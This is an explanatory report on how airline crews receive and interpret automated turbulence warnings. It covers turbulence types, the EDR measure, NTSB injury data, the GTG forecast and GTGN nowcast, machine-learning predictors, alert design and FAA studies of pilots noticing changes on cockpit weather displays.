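# How pilots and flight crews interpret algorithmic turbulence warnings and what explanations they need

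## Turbulence in flight and the people who must act on a warning

Turbulence is irregular motion of the air, made up of eddies (swirling currents that run across the main flow). It shakes an aircraft or changes its height, attitude or speed. Airliners meet it routinely and almost always come through undamaged, but the people inside are more easily hurt. Weather services, airlines and software companies therefore now supply crews with turbulence warnings, which are automated messages or displays about turbulence that is present or expected on or near their route. A crew that receives one may have only minutes to decide whether to seat everyone in the cabin, change altitude, change route or carry on.

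### Kinds of turbulence

Meteorologists sort turbulence by its cause. Convective turbulence comes from the updrafts and downdrafts in and around thunderstorms and other tall clouds. Clear-air turbulence forms where neighbouring layers of air move at different speeds, typically near the jet streams, the narrow bands of fast wind at cruising height. Mountain-wave turbulence begins when wind crosses high ground and the air downwind rises and falls in waves, some of which break. Rough terrain and buildings also stir the air nearer the surface, and every aircraft leaves a turbulent wake.

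Pilots can often see storm clouds by day, and an airliner's weather radar can detect them at night because its beam reflects off rain. Clear-air turbulence is usually invisible and contains too little water to return a radar echo. Mountain waves sometimes form smooth, lens-shaped clouds, but in dry air they are invisible too. Crews depend on forecasts and reports from aircraft ahead to anticipate both.

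Storms can also be hard to see. In February 2019, an Embraer jet cruising at about 34,000 feet near Reno, Nevada, hit severe turbulence for about eight seconds, and a flight attendant was seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, found signs of an updraft inside flat, layered cloud, where the pilots may have been unable to see it.

That accident is one of ten case studies in the NTSB's *Preventing Turbulence-Related Injuries in Air Carrier Operations* (2021), the most detailed official study of who gets hurt and how. Of the 111 turbulence accidents on US airlines from 2009 through 2018, it attributes 64 to storm-related turbulence, 32 to clear-air turbulence, eight to mountain waves and three to wakes, with four unknown. Storm-related turbulence, the kind crews have the best chance of detecting, therefore accounts for more than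 half of the accidents. A crew that detects a storm knows roughly where the danger is but still has to judge how far the rough air extends around it.

### What light, moderate and severe mean

Pilots report how intense turbulence is in standard terms, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines by its effects on the aircraft and the people inside.

| Word | The aircraft | The cabin |
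|---|---|---|
| Light | Slight, erratic changes in altitude or attitude | Slight strain against seat belts; walking and meal service are possible with little or no difficulty |
| Moderate | Larger changes, usually with varying airspeed; the pilots keep control throughout | Definite strain against belts; loose objects move; walking and service are difficult |
| Severe | Large, abrupt changes; the aircraft may be out of control for moments | Belts hold people against violent force; loose objects fly about; walking is impossible |

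A fourth term, "extreme," describes turbulence that makes an aircraft practically impossible to control and may damage its structure. Pilots also use "chop" for light or moderate bumpiness that is quick and fairly rhythmic and barely changes the aircraft's altitude or attitude.

Moderate turbulence is more dangerous than its name suggests. Crews reported moderate turbulence in 46 of the NTSB's 111 accidents and severe turbulence in 49. One airline told the investigators that light and moderate turbulence injured more of its flight attendants than severe turbulence did, because severe encounters are so rare.

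### Eddy dissipation rate

The standard terms for turbulence intensity combine the state of the air with a particular aircraft's response to it. A large jet and a small regional one can cross the same patch and correctly report different intensities. Pilots also differ in judgment, and air traffic controllers complained to the NTSB that some airlines' crews consistently reported higher levels than others. Reporting is voluntary, as the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a US institute that develops turbulence forecasts, points out, so the record has gaps. Busy pilots may also report late or give the wrong location. In one comparison that the NTSB cites, pilots' reported locations differed from automated ones by 25 miles on average.

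US airlines therefore began in 1997 to calculate turbulence intensity from aircraft sensors. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, has adopted the eddy dissipation rate (EDR) as the measure. Large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until friction within the air turns their motion into heat. EDR is the rate at which the air loses energy in this way, and it is higher when the air churns more violently. Software on the aircraft infers EDR from sensor readings of, for example, the aircraft's motion or fluctuations in the airflow around it.

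Aviation products report the cube root of the rate at which turbulence loses energy, because a given aircraft at a given speed shakes roughly in proportion to that cube root. If the reported value doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the aircraft shakes about twice as hard, although the turbulence is losing energy eight times as fast.

The NTSB compares EDR to the state of the sea. Waves of the same height toss a dinghy much more than a tanker. In an aircraft, much of the difference comes from speed and from wing loading, the weight that each square metre of wing supports. An upward gust adds lift roughly in proportion to airspeed, and the jolt is that extra lift divided by the aircraft's weight. At the same speed, a gust jolts an aircraft with twice the wing loading about half as much. The EDR thresholds for moderate and severe turbulence therefore depend on the type of aircraft.

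The ride varies even within one cabin. Pilots at several airlines told the NTSB that turbulence is worst at the back, farthest from the cockpit. The NTSB was uncertain enough about this to ask the FAA for a study of how accelerations vary along the length of an aircraft. Until that is better understood, a mild bump in the cockpit gives a pilot only weak evidence about conditions in the rear galley.

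### Who gets hurt

Under US rules, a turbulence encounter becomes an accident only if it kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Serious injuries include most broken bones and anything that keeps a person in hospital for more than 48 hours. Turbulence accounted for 111 of the 295 accidents on US airlines from 2009 through 2018, or 37.6%. All 111 qualified because of injuries rather than aircraft damage. The share is high partly because other kinds of accident had become rarer. The NTSB found no obvious trend in turbulence accidents per hour flown over the thirty years to 2018. Deaths are very rare. The last one on a US airline before the NTSB's study appeared was in December 1997, when a Boeing 747 met severe turbulence between Japan and Hawaii.

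The 111 accidents seriously injured 123 people: 97 flight attendants, 26 passengers and no pilots. A turbulence warning therefore mostly protects people other than the pilots who decide how to respond to it.

Seat belts explain most of the pattern. Investigators found that 98 of the 123 injured people had no belt fastened and that one, a passenger, did. They could not tell for the other 24. The study has no count of belted people who were unhurt in the same encounters, which a proper comparison of risk would need. But airline passengers spend most of a flight in their seats, so if belts did little, far more than one belted passenger should be among the injured.

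Flight attendants get hurt because their work keeps them on their feet. The largest group, 38 of the 97 injured attendants, were preparing the cabin for landing, and 13 were serving food or drink or doing other cabin service. At least 56 were in the rear galley, where attendants often stand and the ride may be roughest. About half of the accidents happened during descent or approach. In 2001, an industry safety team estimated that a flight attendant's risk of serious injury in turbulence was nearly 24 times a passenger's. Since then, the rate for passengers has fallen, but the rate for flight attendants has not fallen as much.

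More recent counts do not suggest that the problem is shrinking. FAA's *Turbulence* page lists 20 crew members and three passengers seriously injured in 2024, the highest total since its table begins in 2009. These raw counts also rise and fall with the number of flights. Worldwide, Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists 26 turbulence accidents among 101 airliner accidents in 2025, down from 35 the year before, but turbulence was still the most common category for the fourth year running. ICAO attributed nearly three-quarters of serious injuries in scheduled-flight accidents in 2024 to turbulence.

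All these numbers are small relative to the amount of flying. ICAO counted 85 accidents of every kind on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025. Rough air is common, however. NCAR estimates that pilots report moderate or worse turbulence over the United States about 65,000 times a year, including about 5,500 reports of severe or worse turbulence. Several reports may describe one patch, and many encounters go unreported, but neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between tens of thousands of reports and a couple of dozen serious injuries. An individual pilot will fly through a great deal of moderate turbulence in which nobody is seriously hurt, and that experience affects how the pilot interprets the next warning.

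The NTSB also searched the accident files for signs that the pilots had known of the risk. They had known in 59 of the 111 accidents and had not in 33, and the files did not settle the question in the other 19. Telling pilots about the risk is therefore often not enough to prevent an accident. The 59 accidents are not necessarily failed warnings, though, because "aware" covered anything from a mention in the preflight briefing to storms on the radar or a few minutes of light chop. They also can't show how often warnings fail, because nobody has counted the flights on which equally aware crews got everyone seated in time and no accident followed.

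### Who takes part in the decision

The captain has final authority over the flight. The first officer is the second pilot, and the two normally split the work, with one flying while the other monitors the flight and handles the radio. They watch the weather, switch on the seat belt sign, warn the cabin and ask for a new altitude or route. Pilots told the NTSB that some colleagues are more conservative than others with the seat belt sign.

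Flight attendants secure the cabin and then themselves. They rely for information on the captain's briefing before departure and on calls and announcements during the flight. None of the flight attendants the NTSB interviewed had a weather app to use in flight. At every airline in the study, flight attendants could decide for themselves to stop service and sit down. Those interviewed also described their profession as service-oriented and doubted that colleagues would find it easy to start putting their own safety first.

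A dispatcher on the ground plans the flight, follows its progress and, in the United States, shares responsibility for it with the captain. Federal rules require dispatchers to pass on new weather information that may affect safety, which they usually do in short text messages over a data link. Before departure, the dispatcher and captain seldom speak and communicate mostly through the dispatcher's written release. Dispatchers at all the airlines in the study were forbidden to route a flight through forecast severe turbulence, but few airlines had set rules for light or moderate turbulence.

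Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, so a crew under their control needs clearance to change altitude or route. Controllers also pass along reports from other pilots. They told the NTSB that they mostly react when a pilot complains of bumps or asks to deviate. At the time of the study they could not receive automated EDR reports, so a crew could have turbulence information that the controller lacked.

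The crew's own picture comes from a mixture of sources:

- the dispatch release, a largely text-based package with the flight plan and the weather reports and forecasts;
- weather applications on the electronic flight bag, the tablet or installed computer that holds charts and documents, though in 2021 most US regional airlines did not offer these in flight;
- official advisories, chiefly SIGMETs for severe turbulence and AIRMETs for moderate, which often cover very large areas;
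- computed forecasts and nowcasts (very short-range analyses), which map expected turbulence by place and altitude;
- automated EDR reports from other aircraft, where the airline has access to them;
- pilot reports (PIREPs) and informal talk about the ride over the radio;
- messages from the dispatcher during the flight;
- the aircraft's own weather radar;
- the view from the window and the feel of the aircraft.

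Turbulence forecasts and advisories do not always reach the pilots. Most of the encounters in the NTSB's ten case studies occurred where forecasters had predicted moderate or worse turbulence, strong storms or both, yet in three of them the pilots knew of no turbulence advisory.

### Awareness, trust and response

Researchers who study how people work with automated systems have terms for the ways a warning can fail to help. The broadest is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what matters, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

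Suppose a tablet shows a patch of strong turbulence 60 nautical miles ahead at the flight's own altitude. A pilot who sees the patch has reached the first level. At the second level, the pilot understands that the value shown means at least moderate turbulence for this aircraft, and that the flight attendants are in the aisle with carts. At the third, the pilot works out that at a ground speed of 480 knots the aircraft will reach the patch in seven and a half minutes, and considers whether the attendants can put the carts away by then and whether the patch will still be there. The three crews who knew of no advisory missed that information at the first level. A crew that sees the patch but thinks the value means light turbulence has made an error at the second level, which a louder alert would not correct.

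Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is in a given situation. Suppose a warning system is right about mountain waves eight times in ten and about storm-related turbulence four times in ten. A pilot with calibrated trust acts readily on its mountain-wave warnings but checks a second source when it warns of storm-related turbulence.

Crews show trust in a warning system through compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system warns, as when a captain has everyone in the cabin sit down because the tablet has turned red. Reliance is carrying on as normal when the system gives no warning, as when the captain lets the meal service continue because the map ahead is clear. A crew can show much of one and little of the other. Pilots who have had many warnings in smooth air may stop complying but still assume that a blank map means a smooth ride. That assumption is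 unreliable if the map is blank only because no aircraft has recently flown that way.

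## How a turbulence warning is computed and where it can be wrong

A turbulence warning starts with an ordinary weather model, which divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates the wind and temperature at each point. NCAR developed the main US turbulence forecast, Graphical Turbulence Guidance (GTG), and the National Weather Service runs it. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 25-80 Updated* (2026) set March 30, 2026 as the date for version 4.0, which uses a weather model with grid points 3 km apart instead of 13 km. The service issues a new GTG forecast every hour, covering the next 18 hours.

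Even a 3 km grid is too coarse to represent the eddies that shake an airliner. Those eddies are a few metres to a couple of kilometres across, according to *Methods for prediction of aircraft turbulence and their validation* (Sharman, 2023). A model with points 25 metres apart would need 14,400 times as many points at each altitude as a 3 km grid, and no weather service can run one for daily forecasting. Graphical Turbulence Guidance (GTG) therefore calculates features of the larger flow that tend to produce turbulence, assuming that energy passes from the larger flow down to the small eddies.

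### Inferring turbulence from the larger flow

Meteorologists call each of these calculations a diagnostic. The classical one is the Richardson number:

Ri = N² / S²

N² measures the stability of the air, meaning how strongly air tends to return to its original level after being pushed up or down. S is the vertical wind shear, the change in wind with height. Stability suppresses turbulence and shear generates it, and in theory turbulence can develop once Ri drops below 0.25. If N² is 0.0001 per second squared and the wind strengthens by 20 metres per second over one kilometre of height, then S is 0.02 per second, S² is 0.0004 per second squared, and Ri = N²/S² = 0.25.

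A weather model can easily miss turbulence caused by strong shear in a thin layer. If the grid smooths the shear to half its true value, S² falls to a quarter of its true value and Ri rises from 0.25 to 1, so turbulent air looks stable. Forecasters therefore have to choose a practical cutoff by comparing the model with past flights. Foudad, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) found in *A Generalized Richardson Number Diagnostic for Turbulence in the Free Atmosphere* that a cutoff of 2.165, nearly nine times the theoretical value of 0.25, best separated turbulent from smooth air on a 31 km grid.

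Other diagnostics use horizontal changes in the wind as well. The Ellrod index multiplies vertical shear by deformation, a measure of how the horizontal wind stretches and skews a parcel of air. Foudad and colleagues added horizontal changes to the Richardson number itself:

Ri = N² / [S² + 5,000 × (divergence² + deformation²)]

Divergence is the rate at which air spreads out horizontally. Both horizontal terms are tiny compared with the vertical shear, so they are multiplied by 5,000, which represents the ratio of horizontal to vertical mixing, to make them comparable. On December 9, 2017, aircraft sent 46 reports of moderate or greater turbulence over six hours. The classical number flagged the locations of 54% of them, and the extended number flagged 83%.

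For their main test, Foudad and colleagues compared the diagnostics with 247.7 million automated reports from airliners between 2017 and 2024. They counted an EDR of 0.20 or more as moderate or greater turbulence.

| Diagnostic | Turbulent reports detected | Smooth reports wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Richardson number | 71.2% | 20.5% | 0.823 |
| Ellrod index | 72.4% | 19.4% | 0.834 |
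| Extended Richardson number | 76.2% | 20.7% | 0.855 |

AUC, the area under the curve of detections plotted against false detections, summarises performance over every cutoff. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers chose the factor of 5,000 and the cutoffs on the same reports they used for scoring, but with 192,447 turbulent reports and so few numbers to adjust, this can't have inflated the results much.

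A more serious limitation is that the weather data came from a reconstruction of past conditions. A forecast made hours ahead would add errors in wind and temperature. Also, only 0.08% of the reports were turbulent, so most of the air that any of these diagnostics flags is smooth.

### Converting and combining the diagnostics

The diagnostics have different units, so GTG converts each one to EDR. GTG and ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, both do this by matching the distribution of each diagnostic's values to the distribution of EDR that aircraft have measured. For example, 0.08% of reports in the data from Foudad and colleagues reach an EDR of 0.20. If 0.08% of a diagnostic's values reach some level, the software would label that level 0.20. Over a long period, this gives the forecast about the right amount of strong turbulence, but it doesn't make the forecast better at locating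 turbulence at a particular time.

GTG then takes a weighted average:

GTG = W₁D₁ + W₂D₂ + W₃D₃ + …

Each D is a diagnostic converted to EDR, and each W is its weight. Sharman, Tebaldi and colleagues describe the original system in *An Integrated Approach to Mid- and Upper-Level Turbulence Forecasting*. It set the weights to give the best match to recent pilot reports. The weights now vary with altitude and the cause of the turbulence. GTG makes separate estimates for clear-air, mountain-wave and storm-related turbulence and uses the highest at each point.

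Sharman reports that the average performs better than the individual diagnostics. But the average hides disagreement among them. With equal weights, values of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 average 0.22, and so do 0.05, 0.21 and 0.40. In the second case one diagnostic indicates smooth air and another severe turbulence, but the map looks the same. Partly for this reason, researchers are working on forecasts that give a probability instead, for example by counting how many diagnostics exceed a threshold.

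The US forecast only recently, in version 4.0, added a diagnostic for storm-related turbulence, the kind most often involved in accidents. The diagnostic covers turbulence inside storm clouds, so it may not capture turbulence in the clear air beside them. An individual storm can also grow and decay faster than an hourly forecast can follow, and Sharman concludes that such turbulence needs a nowcast.

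### From forecast to nowcast

NCAR built the GTG Nowcast (GTGN) for decisions during the flight. The National Weather Service (2026) began running it for the public on July 30, 2026. For several years before that, NCAR had supplied the data to licensed users. GTGN covers the contiguous United States on the same 3 km grid, at 51 heights up to 50,000 feet.

Every 15 minutes, GTGN takes a GTG forecast made one or two hours earlier and adjusts it, point by point, toward recent observations. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-08* (2026) lists pilot reports, automated EDR reports, ground radar, lightning and surface weather stations as inputs, and the July announcement also mentions satellite data.

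NCAR's radar algorithm uses the spread of speeds among the raindrops in each small volume of air. Churning air moves the drops at many different speeds, and the software converts that spread into EDR. The display pilots usually see shows the strength of the rain echo, which is a poor guide to turbulence. According to *Aviation Turbulence Nowcasting* (Deierling, Pearson and colleagues, 2023), the algorithm combines data from about 140 US radars into a new three-dimensional map every five minutes. Like other methods based on weather radar, it misses clear-air turbulence. Coverage is thin over the western mountains and absent over the open ocean, and NCAR added lightning data to help fill those gaps.

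Pilot reports need more conversion. GTGN translates a rating such as "moderate" into an EDR value based on the type of aircraft that sent the report. GTGN cannot correct a wrong location, and Sharman finds that half of pilot reports are more than 23 km off, or nearly eight squares of the 3 km grid.

Some of the observations are already old when GTGN uses them. *The Graphical Turbulence Guidance Nowcast (GTGN) Product* (Deierling, Pearson and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from May 2019 in which a nowcast for 16:00 was built from a two-hour forecast, a radar map from 15:55 and aircraft reports from the previous hour. Crews would have used that nowcast until 16:15.

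Even so, the observations help. *Assessment of the Graphical Turbulence Guidance, Nowcast (GTGN)* (Wandishin, Paulik and colleagues, 2016) compared an earlier version of GTGN with the two-hour forecasts it started from, over one summer and one winter. In winter, the nowcast had fewer misses and fewer false alarms. A nowcast 45 minutes old still did much better than the corresponding forecast, so a crew whose tablet has missed an update or two should not dismiss the map.

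GTG performs worse in summer. GTGN recovered much of that loss by detecting events the forecast missed, but only when the evaluators lowered the EDR threshold for counting a warning. An app that keeps the same threshold all year would therefore lose some of that benefit in the storm season. Both comparisons used the older 13 km version, and the 3 km version should show narrower patches of turbulence and mark less of the sky as rough.

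### Sharing measured turbulence

An automated EDR report is itself calculated. Sharman describes how the software reads data from the aircraft's computers about eight times a second, calculates the vertical wind, and splits the record into overlapping ten-second windows. In each window, it measures how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency. In well-developed turbulence, that amount falls as frequency to the power −5/3. This fixes the shape of the curve, so the software only has to find its height, which is proportional to the square of EDR.

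The fit uses fluctuations between 0.5 and 3.5 cycles per second. At an airspeed of 480 knots, these correspond to eddies roughly 70 to 490 metres across, well within the range that shakes an airliner. A new window begins every five seconds, and the software records the average and peak of the 12 values produced each minute. An isolated jolt may not fit the assumed curve, so its EDR value is less reliable.

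How often an aircraft transmits these values depends on the airline, because each message costs money. An aircraft typically sends reports at intervals and an extra one when it meets significant turbulence. Some airlines also worry that the data could be used against them in court. As of 2023, only Delta's and Southwest's reports were in the US government's archive of aircraft weather data, while other airlines kept theirs proprietary.

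The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, pools automated reports in a paid service called Turbulence Aware, so that crews can see what other airlines' aircraft have measured. These readings don't have to be inferred from a weather model, but each one covers only one flight path at one moment. They are most useful on busy routes, where another aircraft has recently flown ahead at the same altitude, and there may be none available on an empty ocean route at night.

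NCAR is also trying to calculate EDR from ADS-B, the position and speed signals that aircraft already broadcast. This would add data from many more aircraft at no transmission cost. But the signals arrive only about once a second and give vertical speed in steps of about 0.3 metres per second, which is coarse for measuring small eddies.

Cockpit applications often combine several of these products. *New cockpit app helps pilots dodge turbulence* (Case, 2026) describes eWAS+, an application from the aviation technology company SITA that draws on more than ten weather providers. The application shows the conditions expected at each point when the aircraft gets there, which on a long flight may be hours after the crew looks at the map.

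### Machine-learning predictors

A machine learning model learns from past cases how to combine the diagnostics, replacing the hand-built weighting. In *Predictive Modeling of High-Altitude Clear Air Turbulence in the United States*, Gökdeniz and Ülkü (2026) trained several such models on pilot reports from 2022 through 2024. The models used weather diagnostics, location, and features of the reporting aircraft, such as wing loading, to predict whether the pilot had reported clear-air turbulence or none.

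The best model used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. It detected 80.9% of the turbulent cases and wrongly flagged about 15% of the smooth ones, with an AUC of 0.904. This is higher than the extended Richardson number's AUC of 0.855, but the tests were very different. Gökdeniz and Ülkü used 19,213 turbulent reports and an equal number of smooth ones, and divided them at random between training and testing. Reports from two pilots who hit the same patch half an hour apart could therefore end up on opposite sides of the split, which would inflate the model's score because it would be tested on weather that was also in its training data. A test on a later year would be fairer.

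The model also relied heavily on location, with longitude and latitude ranking above every weather diagnostic. This makes some sense because mountains tend to cause turbulence in the same places. But pilot reports also cluster where traffic is dense, so a model can learn where pilots tend to report turbulence as easily as where the air is rough.

Adding the aircraft features raised detection of moderate-to-severe cases from 84.5% to 86.6%. The share of smooth cases wrongly flagged also rose, from about 13.7% to 15%, and the AUC stayed at 0.928. The aircraft data seem to have mostly made the model warn more often, which is disappointing given how much the ride depends on the aircraft.

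Gökdeniz and Ülkü cite an earlier model from 2020 that was trained on automated EDR reports instead of pilot reports and reached an AUC of up to 0.906. Automated reports are more precise, so they are probably the better training labels.

Commercial claims are harder to assess. DoNews' *AI系统提升湍流预测准确率至90%助力航空安全* (2026), a news brief labelled as model-generated, credits the SkyPath system with about 90% accuracy for moderate or greater turbulence 24 hours ahead. It cites no study, and "accuracy" could mean several things. A system that predicted smooth air everywhere would be right about 99.9% of the reports that Foudad and colleagues used. The useful figures are how much turbulence a system detects and how often it wrongly flags smooth air as turbulent, measured on flights that were not used to develop it. The weather company DTN (2023) did publish a comparison of its own forecast with observations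 and with GTG, but it used GTG 2.5, which the Weather Service has since replaced.

### One alert, step by step

Crews using a map still have to find their own aircraft on it and look ahead. In 2015, the FAA and NCAR were testing software that would do this automatically and send a text message to the cockpit. Lindholm, Frazier and colleagues (2015) describe the design in *Demonstrating Feasibility of Tactical Turbulence Alerts*. It used an early form of GTGN, and they planned to try it with pilots in a simulator.

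The software projects the aircraft's position about three minutes ahead, presumably to allow for the time needed to compute and deliver the message. An aircraft with a ground speed of 480 knots covers 24 nautical miles in that time. From the projected position, the software searches an area 100 nautical miles long and up to 60 wide. It classifies turbulence there as light where the EDR is above 0.15, moderate above 0.22 and severe above 0.34.

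The crew then receives a line of text with the date, time, flight, altitude and heading. One sample for a flight at 40,000 feet ends "Moderate Turbulence ahead at JAN294021". JAN is the nearest radio beacon, 294 is the direction in degrees from the beacon to the turbulence, and 021 is the distance in nautical miles. To find how far the turbulence is from the aircraft, the crew has to plot that point or enter it in the navigation computer. The sample for light turbulence gives no location.

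The longest possible warning is the time the aircraft takes to cross the 100-nautical-mile search area, which is 15 minutes at 400 knots and 12.5 minutes at 480 knots. If the turbulence is halfway across, the crew has half that time. If the message takes five minutes to arrive instead of three, a crew flying at 480 knots loses two minutes of warning and is already 16 nautical miles inside the area when it arrives.

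The interval between searches can also leave part of the route unsearched. The sample messages are all timed at 3, 18, 33 or 48 minutes past the hour, which is consistent with one search for each 15-minute nowcast. At 400 knots the aircraft flies 100 nautical miles between searches, so each search area begins where the last one ended. At 480 knots it flies 120, and 20 nautical miles of the route would go unsearched between two areas. Lindholm and colleagues described the settings as adjustable, and repeating the search every few minutes on the same nowcast would close the gap.

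Meanwhile the turbulence may move. A storm travelling at 40 knots covers 10 nautical miles in 15 minutes, and a patch of clear-air turbulence drifting at 100 knots covers 25. Sharman puts the typical length of a continuous patch at about 60 km, or 32 nautical miles, so the clear-air patch could move most of its length before the next update. Mountain waves tend to stay near the mountains that cause them, so an old warning about them is more useful.

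The search area is wide enough that turbulence well to one side of the route can trigger a message that it is "ahead", and the crew may then fly past it in smooth air. A narrower area would cause fewer of these alerts but would miss patches that drift across the route.

Lindholm and colleagues describe the system's messages on a flight from Oklahoma City to Denver in November 2014. At 18:33 the message warned of moderate turbulence ahead. At 18:48 the software found no turbulence in the new search area and reported "Clear". That word overstates the evidence, which was only that no EDR value in the area had reached the threshold for light turbulence.

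### How the errors appear in the cockpit

Each step can go wrong in its own way, but the crew sees only the final map or message and then feels the ride.

| Error | A likely cause | What the crew may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The model misplaces the jet stream, or a pilot reports the wrong position | Smooth air inside the marked patch and bumps outside it |
| Altitude | The rough layer is thin or lies between the levels on the display | A smooth ride while an aircraft 2,000 feet higher reports bumps |
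| Timing | The reports are old, or the patch has moved or died out | Bumps that come early, late or never |
| Intensity | Averaging lowers a peak, or the thresholds suit another aircraft | Bumps in the right place but stronger or weaker than the warning |
| Missing storm turbulence | A storm has grown since the last update, or no radar covers it | A clear map beside a building cloud |
| Gaps in reporting traffic | No equipped aircraft has flown there recently | A blank area that looks the same as smooth air |

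The display can add an altitude error even when the computation is right. GTGN calculates EDR every 1,000 feet, but the Weather Service's experimental web page in February 2026 showed it only every 3,000 feet. A crew at 35,000 feet would have had to use the maps for 33,000 and 36,000 feet. The page also offered a map of the highest value anywhere above 18,000 feet, where a red patch on the route could come from a level 15,000 feet below the aircraft.

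Intensity errors can arise from how EDR values are labeled light, moderate or severe. NCAR derived its thresholds of 0.15, 0.22 and 0.34 for these labels by matching about 110,000 pairs of pilot and automated reports from Boeing 757s and 737s. The ICAO thresholds of 2001 were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. An EDR of 0.25 is moderate on NCAR's scale but light on ICAO's, and 0.40 is severe on NCAR's but moderate on ICAO's, so two applications can use the same data and give the crew different warnings.

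A crew that has a smooth ride after a warning can't tell from that alone which step failed, or whether any did. The turbulence may have been 20 miles to the left, 2,000 feet higher or half an hour earlier. It may also have been exactly where the map showed it, and the crew missed it by changing altitude. Researchers who score the forecasts have the same difficulty, because pilots avoid air they expect to be rough and so send fewer reports from places where the warnings were right.

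## How pilots notice a warning and read its severity and probability

A weather map on a tablet can update without a sound. If a patch on the route turns from yellow to red, the crew finds out only if one of them looks at the tablet and notices the change. The closest evidence on how often pilots notice such changes comes from FAA simulator experiments with private pilots. These pilots flew alone, and their symbols showed cloud and visibility at airports instead of turbulence, so the results are better evidence about the visual task than about how an airline crew would perform.

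### Noticing a change on the display

In *General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment and Decision-Making* (Ahlstrom, Racine and colleagues, 2019), 93 private pilots flew for 35 minutes with a weather tablet in the cockpit. Pale symbols on its map marked airports where a pilot could fly by eye, and dark blue symbols marked airports where low cloud or poor visibility required flying on instruments. The symbol at the destination turned dark blue after 10 minutes, five others did after 19 and one more after 30. The researchers paused the flight at 11, 20 and 35 minutes, covered the displays and asked the pilots about changes they had noticed.

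According to the counts in the results, pilots who saw triangular symbols had a detection rate of 26% (36 of 138 opportunities), and those who saw round ones had a rate of 31% (44 of 141). The abstract gives rates of 52% and 62%. These are exactly double, which looks like an arithmetic slip, so the counts are the figures to use.

The lower figures give little sign that bolder symbols helped pilots notice changes. In an earlier FAA simulator study by Ahlstrom and Suss, *Now you see me, now you don't* (2014), pilots detected 25% of the changes when triangles turned from light blue to yellow and 62% when circles turned from white to red. Ahlstrom and colleagues attributed the gap to contrast and made both kinds of symbol bolder. By the abstract's figures, detection of triangles then doubled, but by the counts it barely moved and detection of circles fell by half. The pilots and the flight were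 different, so the bolder symbols may not have caused that drop. When the researchers pooled five experiments, the higher-contrast symbols raised detection by about 12%, with an uncertainty range from 15% worse to 52% better.

Detection improved during the flight. Across both groups, 10 of the 93 pilots noticed the first change, 26 the second and 44 the third. The test design may explain much of this improvement. After the first pause, the pilots knew what the researchers would ask, and they had five minutes to spot the last change but only one minute for each of the others. The first result, about one pilot in nine, probably best reflects normal flight, when pilots don't expect to be questioned. But it may understate detection, since a pilot who checks the map every few minutes might have noticed the change later.

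People tend to notice movement on a display while they are watching it, but if they look away and back, they have to compare the new picture with their memory of the old one, which they do badly. Psychologists call this problem change blindness. A pilot flying alone sees the weather display in short glances. An airline crew has a second pilot to monitor the flight, which should help, though both may be busy when the map updates.

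Ahlstrom and colleagues concluded that a change of colour is not enough and suggested adding a vibration. In a briefing on its cockpit weather research, FAA (2015) had already reported that the best notifications combined brief text with a tone or vibration that reflected the message's priority.

A second experiment by Ahlstrom and colleagues tested an "active reminder". Private pilots flew up a narrowing Alaskan fjord while visibility fell from 25 nautical miles to one. About half had a tablet with a map of rain and forecast visibility, and the rest had no weather display. The reminder was a blue line that appeared on the map between the aircraft and the hazard when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles of rain or an area of poor forecast visibility.

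Of about 50 pilots in each group, eight with the reminder and 15 without it flew on into the one-mile visibility. Afterwards, 63% of the pilots with the reminder correctly answered whether they had come within 20 nautical miles of the rain, compared with 33% of those without it. This comparison may overstate the effect of the blue line, because the pilots who had it also had the map and the forecast, which could have produced the benefit on their own.

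An airline version would need a different trigger. At 120 knots, a light aircraft takes ten minutes to cover 20 nautical miles. At 480 knots, an airliner takes two and a half minutes, which leaves flight attendants little time to put away the carts. A reminder based on flying time instead of distance would suit both aircraft.

### Reading the severity

After noticing a warning, a crew has to work out how rough the ride will be. The display may show a word, a colour or an EDR value, but pilots learn what these mean from turbulence they have felt before, and two pilots may describe the same turbulence with different words.

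Turbulence reports from ordinary flights vary with the aircraft as well as with the pilot's judgment, so Bass, Campbell and colleagues (2000) tested airline pilots in a full-motion simulator for *An analysis of commercial airline pilot turbulence assessments*. The pilots rated the ride in smooth air, light turbulence and moderate turbulence, with no clouds or contrails outside to guide them. The experiment did not include severe turbulence, so it does not show how reliably pilots tell moderate from severe, a distinction that airline rules depend on heavily.

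An EDR value does not rely on a pilot's judgment, but its severity label depends on the thresholds used. In addition to the NCAR and 2001 ICAO thresholds, there are National Weather Service GTG thresholds for three sizes of aircraft and a revised ICAO set.

| Scheme | Light from | Moderate from | Severe from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG, light aircraft | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| GTG, medium aircraft | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
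| GTG, heavy aircraft | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| NCAR, from Boeing 737 and 757 reports | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| ICAO, 2001 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| ICAO, revised | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A Boeing 737 is a medium aircraft on GTG's scale, and a large long-haul jet is a heavy one. At an EDR of 0.22, the 737 has moderate turbulence and the long-haul jet has light turbulence. If the long-haul crew reports "light", a 737 crew a few minutes behind should allow for something worse.

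The severity label for a given EDR also depends on the thresholds used. ICAO's revised thresholds, which apply to a medium-sized airliner in normal cruising flight, reclassified an EDR of 0.25 from light to moderate. A pilot looking at a red patch therefore needs to know which aircraft and thresholds the application assumes.

Pilots are aware of at least part of this problem. In a survey by AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and private pilots, 49% of respondents saw limitations in the turbulence information they had, and one commented that the severity categories depend on the type of aircraft.

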